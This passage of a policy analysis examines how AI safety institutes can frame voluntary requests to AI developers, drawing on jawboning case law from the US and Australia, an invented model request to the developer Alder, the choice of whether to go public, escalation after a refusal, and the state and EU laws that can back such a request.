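The *Murthy* plaintiffs failed because they could not show what the firms would have done without being asked, which researchers also struggle to establish. This should not reassure officials much, because a letter that names one post and gets a quick response provides that evidence.

These cases protect speech, so they cover only some of what an AI institute might ask. Under them, a request to test a model's hacking ability carries little legal risk. A request to stop a model giving lawful answers about an election carries much more, although courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech. Asking a developer to withhold a critical research paper would be riskier still. So would asking a cloud company to drop a developer for criticising the government, because Vullo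 allegedly put pressure on the NRA in a similar way, through its insurers.

CAISI, like the Rhode Island commission, cannot punish anyone, but its requests could still come across as threats. If the commerce secretary joins the call, for example, a developer may reasonably hear a threat that CAISI's staff never intended. The American constitution does not bind Britain's AISI, but AISI still has to act within its powers.

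### American rulings and settlements in 2026

The clearest recent ruling against officials concerns tools for reporting sightings of immigration agents. The maker of Eyes Up, an app for saving videos of the agents, sued together with the woman who ran the Chicago Facebook group that Meta removed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*, a federal judge granted them a preliminary injunction on 17 April. He found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removals and hinting that the companies might face prosecution. In August he refused to dismiss the case.

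However, the judge cannot make Facebook or Apple restore what they removed (Eric Goldman's blog, *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, 2026). The tools had already been unavailable for months, so an unlawful request can still get officials what they wanted.

The *Murthy* plaintiffs settled with the Trump administration in March. The *Consent Decree*, from the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, bars three federal agencies for ten years from threatening five social media platforms to make them suppress the plaintiffs' posts. The decree is narrow, and DiResta stresses that it contains no finding that anyone broke the law. She argues that by then both sides wanted the same story told. The decree's exceptions are more useful to someone drafting a request. The agencies may still give platforms information "that the companies are free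 to use as they wish", and may call a post wrong, provided they don't add a threat.

The most relevant case for AI developers is a contract dispute that began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its model Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits.

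Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products.

In August 2026, a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Officials' whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that they wrote after two of the three measures. The two threats also contradicted each other, since a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it. The judge accepted, however, that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

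The August ruling did not end the dispute. Anthropic was also fighting a separate designation under a different statute (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). An institute should still learn from the August ruling by writing down its reasons before it acts and keeping any response to a refusal separate from what the developer has said in public.

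Congress may add another remedy. In June, Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz introduced the JAWBONE Act, a bill against government pressure to suppress speech. Masnick and Gellis cover it in *jawboning*, their posts on such pressure for the site Techdirt. Masnick calls the bill "not bad" and expects that it would expose the Trump administration to lawsuits.

### When a request counts as a decision

Australia's eSafety Commissioner lost a case because an informal alert looked too much like an order. In June 2024 an eSafety officer contacted X about a post in which Celine Baumgarten criticised a queer club for primary school pupils and identified the person running it. The officer had concluded that the post did not meet the legal threshold for abuse, so she could not order X to remove it and instead reported it as a possible breach of X's own rules.

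However, she sent the alert through the portal that X uses for legal requests, and her message began by describing eSafety's role under the Online Safety Act in "ensuring the rapid removal" of abusive material. X hid the post in Australia 73 minutes later. It had done nothing for three days after the complainant reported the post herself, so the tribunal that heard Baumgarten's challenge inferred that the alert had caused the removal. (Instagram left the same post up.)

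In *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed eSafety's appeal against a tribunal's ruling that its alert was a removal notice, which Baumgarten could ask the tribunal to review. The tribunal had considered what the alert would convey to a reasonable recipient, regardless of what the officer meant by it. Once the tribunal had classed the alert as a removal notice, eSafety accepted that the notice was invalid. *The Government is not the same as us*, a commentary on the case published by AUSPUBLAW, compares the alert to an official telling people to stop smoking, because many more people will obey an official than a passer-by, whether or not the official has any authority.

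The ruling does not end informal requests. eSafety points out that one of the three judges was inclined to think the commissioner may make requests with no immediate legal consequences. The other two left the question open. After this ruling, an institute should not send a voluntary request through a channel that a company keeps for legal demands, or cite a statute without explaining that the statute doesn't require the company to agree.

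A related risk for American agencies is that a request will count as a rule, as Congress's auditors decided the leveraged lending guidance did. The Congressional Review Act exempts rules of "particular applicability", so a letter to one developer about one model is safer than a standing policy for the whole industry. But a developer is more likely to agree if its rivals get the same request. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more companies, even if answering is voluntary. CAISI can stay below ten by writing only to the leading developers.

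### A model request

In this invented example, an institute has found a problem in Alder 5, a new model from the developer Alder. The institute writes on Monday 11 January 2027.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| The act | Please limit Alder 5 to your 40 current trial customers until noon on 25 January. You told us on 5 January that you planned a general release on 14 January. |
| The reason | Last week our staff used Alder 5, with its safeguards on, to attack a program that hospitals use to store records. Seven of 20 attempts succeeded. The program's maker expects to issue a fix by 22 January. We have not tested whether models already on sale can do the same. |
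| The date for a reply | Please tell us by noon on 13 January whether you will do this in full, in part or not at all. |
| The end | The request ends at noon on 25 January, or when the maker issues the fix, if that is sooner. It will not renew itself. If we want more time, we will write again and give new reasons. |
| Checking | Please tell us on 18 and 25 January how many customers have access. We will also check from an ordinary account that the model is not on general sale. |
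| Refusal | This is a request. You will break no law by refusing it, and we have no power to penalise you. Any legal duties you already have, such as reporting incidents, are unaffected. |

The first part names one act and gives a number, so nobody can argue later about whether Alder did it. Some evidence suggests that this clarity matters. American banks cut their leveraged lending only after supervisors clarified what the guidance covered, though closer scrutiny at the same time may explain the change. Recording Alder's planned release date shows that the institute is asking for a delay of 11 days rather than 14, and gives later researchers an estimate of what Alder would have done without the request.

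The evidence that giving a reason helps comes mostly from cases where OpenAI and Anthropic fixed flaws after testers described them. No trial has compared the same request with and without a reason, so the size of the effect is unknown. Admitting a gap in the testing in the last sentence of the reason may weaken the request a little, but Alder would probably raise the point anyway, as Anthropic did about the jailbreak of Fable 5.

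An end date should make a request easier to accept, because the developer knows the most it can lose. The FDIC's open-ended letters on crypto show what can happen without one. The ECB's dividend request had an end date, and every bank still free to comply did so, but the request differed from the FDIC's letters in many other ways. Nobody seems to have compared identical requests with and without an end date. The promise not to renew automatically also protects the institute's next request, because a developer that has seen a two-week pause become a three-month one will doubt every later end date.

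The evidence for checking compliance is stronger. In the American payroll tax trial, visits worked far better than letters. But an officer who visits does more than check, and the tax agency could punish employers who didn't pay, so a follow-up call from an institute would probably have a smaller effect. General release is at least easy to observe, whereas if the institute had asked Alder to stop using the model inside the company, it would have had to rely on Alder's word.

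Research on individuals suggests that telling a developer it can refuse a request will not make it more likely to do so. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the "But You Are Free" Compliance-Gaining Technique* (Carpenter, 2013) combined 42 studies in which people heard a request, sometimes with a reminder that they were free to say no. The reminder generally made them more likely to agree. But the requests were mostly for small favours, and the effect was weaker when people did not have to act at once. A company deciding whether to delay a product is closer to that weaker case, and it will consult its lawyers. There seems to be no such trial with firms.

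The legal reason for including the sentence is stronger, and it led eSafety to change the wording of its alerts. The statement also has to be true in practice. If the institute intends to pass a refusal to a minister or another regulator, it should say so plainly in the letter. Officials should not say anything on the phone that they would not put in the letter, because a court may consider the two together, as the Supreme Court did with Vullo's conversations and letters.

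The institute should send the letter both to the safety staff it usually deals with and to someone who can delay the release. It should assume that outsiders will eventually read the letter, since a court case made even the FDIC's confidential letters public.

### Whether to go public

An institute can make its request in public from the start, publish it after a refusal, or never publish it. The best evidence on publicity comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the American safety agency OSHA began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties, usually at least $40,000. An employer fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but was far more likely to get a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared what happened at other workplaces near employers just above and just below this cutoff.

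After an OSHA press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Injuries fell too. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

The design is strong, but an institute's situation differs from OSHA's. OSHA named employers that its inspectors had accused of breaking the law, whereas an institute would name a developer that had lawfully declined a request, and the public might side with the developer. The 73% also measures the response of other employers, who presumably did not want to be named next. The equivalent for AI would be a change at Alder's rivals, so publishing Alder's refusal might help the institute's next request more than this one.

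Publicity could also make the institute lose access to unreleased models. Developers share them because they trust the institute to be discreet, and they can stop at any time. No study has measured how often publicity would lead developers to stop, but an official can work out how likely that would have to be for publicity to do more harm than good.

Suppose publishing would raise the chance that Alder complies from 40% to 60%, but carry a 10% risk that Alder refuses to share its next eight models. The expected gain is 0.2 times the value of the delay, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 8, or 0.8 times the value of testing one model. Publishing is therefore worthwhile only if the delay is worth more than four tests. It may be worth that much when a flaw endangers hospitals, but for most requests it probably isn't, unless Alder's example would also sway its rivals.

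It is better to agree on the rules for publication before anyone refuses. The testing agreement could let the institute publish yearly counts of its requests and of how many developers complied in full, in part or not at all, and name developers a fixed time after each release. Publication would then look less like revenge, and the institute could not announce only its successes. The institute should also tell the developer before the press, and should never publish enough detail for someone to repeat an attack.

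Regulators can usually criticise a company in public without breaking the law. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court quoted an earlier appeals court, which doubted that criticising or embarrassing a company endangers anyone's First Amendment rights if officials threaten no sanction.

### After a refusal

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of what a regulator should do when a firm does not cooperate. It describes an enforcement pyramid with persuasion at the base. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Most cases stay at the base because firms know the regulator can escalate.

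An AI institute has the base of this pyramid and little else, so its steps look different.

The regulator should first ask Alder why it objects. Alder may have misread the request, or may know that it is unnecessary, for instance because the hospital program's maker has already issued the fix. A day is enough for this.

If Alder still objects, the institute can narrow the request. It might ask Alder to release the model on time but block it from helping to find software flaws until 25 January. An official can keep trimming a request until it covers only what the developer was going to do anyway, so the institute should decide on the smallest useful version before it starts to negotiate.

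The next step is to ask Alder's rivals to accept the same limit on comparable models. This can change Alder's answer, as it changed Larch's. The institute should write to each developer separately and let each decide alone, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products could break American antitrust law. An official's encouragement would not necessarily protect them.

The institute can then publish the refusal, if its rules allow, or refer the matter to a body with enforcement powers. A referral will often involve confidential test results, so the testing agreement should specify who may see them. The last step is to ask for a law. A new law cannot help with Alder 5, but a careful record of refusals would give legislators better evidence than they have now.

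The six steps could easily take longer than the 11 days at stake. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) argues that competition and a firm's own culture may affect its response more than the regulator's last move does. It also argues that climbing an enforcement pyramid step by step can be wasteful or dangerous when the potential harm is catastrophic, and that a regulator may need to start higher up. In an urgent case, the institute should therefore contact the body with powers on the first day and tell Alder that it has done so.

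In *Smart Regulation* (1998), Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky suggested a way round the missing upper levels. Industry associations, insurers, large customers and other parties can put pressure on a firm when the state cannot. For example, an institute could ask hospitals to wait before buying Alder 5. This is reasonable if the institute describes the test to them accurately. It becomes risky if the institute has power over the hospitals, or if it is really targeting something Alder has said.

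Escalating too quickly can also be a mistake, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. The two sides exchanged drafts for nearly three months, then Hegseth moved to his most severe threats in one meeting and gave Anthropic three days to answer, but it still refused. A company may still refuse under a severe threat if it thinks the request contradicts its purpose, and this threat also led to a court victory for Anthropic.

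A weak institute has another reason to escalate sparingly. If it publishes a refusal, refers it to a body that does nothing, and then has no further step to take, every developer learns how little the institute can do about a refusal. It may do better to accept some refusals quietly and save the later steps for the few requests that matter most.

### Laws that can back a request

Several laws now give other bodies some power over developers.

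| Law | What developers must do | What it adds to the request to Alder |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | A possible fine if the release breaks Alder's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A fast report if something goes wrong |
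| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year | An outside view of Alder's safeguards, but not yet |
| The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Supply information and access for evaluation, and reduce serious risks | A possible restriction or withdrawal within the EU |

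New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, and the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California's maximum is $1 million per violation. These are small sums for a leading developer. The state laws mostly require disclosure, and none of the duties in the table requires a developer to lend a model to an institute or delay a release. According to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

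California's law could help an institute indirectly, because it requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and lets the state's attorney general seek a fine if it doesn't. Well before any dispute, an institute could ask Alder to promise in its framework that it will wait up to 14 days when a government tester reports a serious flaw. Alder could refuse, or remove the promise later, but it would have to publish and explain any important change. Breaking the promise while it was still in the framework would be unlawful. Alder's lawyers will know this, so the institute should expect them to negotiate the wording closely.

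The federal government may also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer that expects the courts to strike down a law has less reason to worry about it.

The EU has the only law in the table that could keep a model off the market. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making such a request, it can hold talks with the developer and make any resulting commitments binding. These powers are the closest AI regulation comes to a complete enforcement pyramid, but they are only four months old.

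AISI and CAISI cannot use these powers themselves, and the Commission has no duty to act for them. The Commission would also have to establish a serious risk within the EU, which could take much longer than 11 days. Alder might respond by releasing the model outside the EU first. Even so, the institute could send the Commission its test results if the testing agreement allows, and Alder would know that refusing AISI or CAISI might lead to questions from the Commission.
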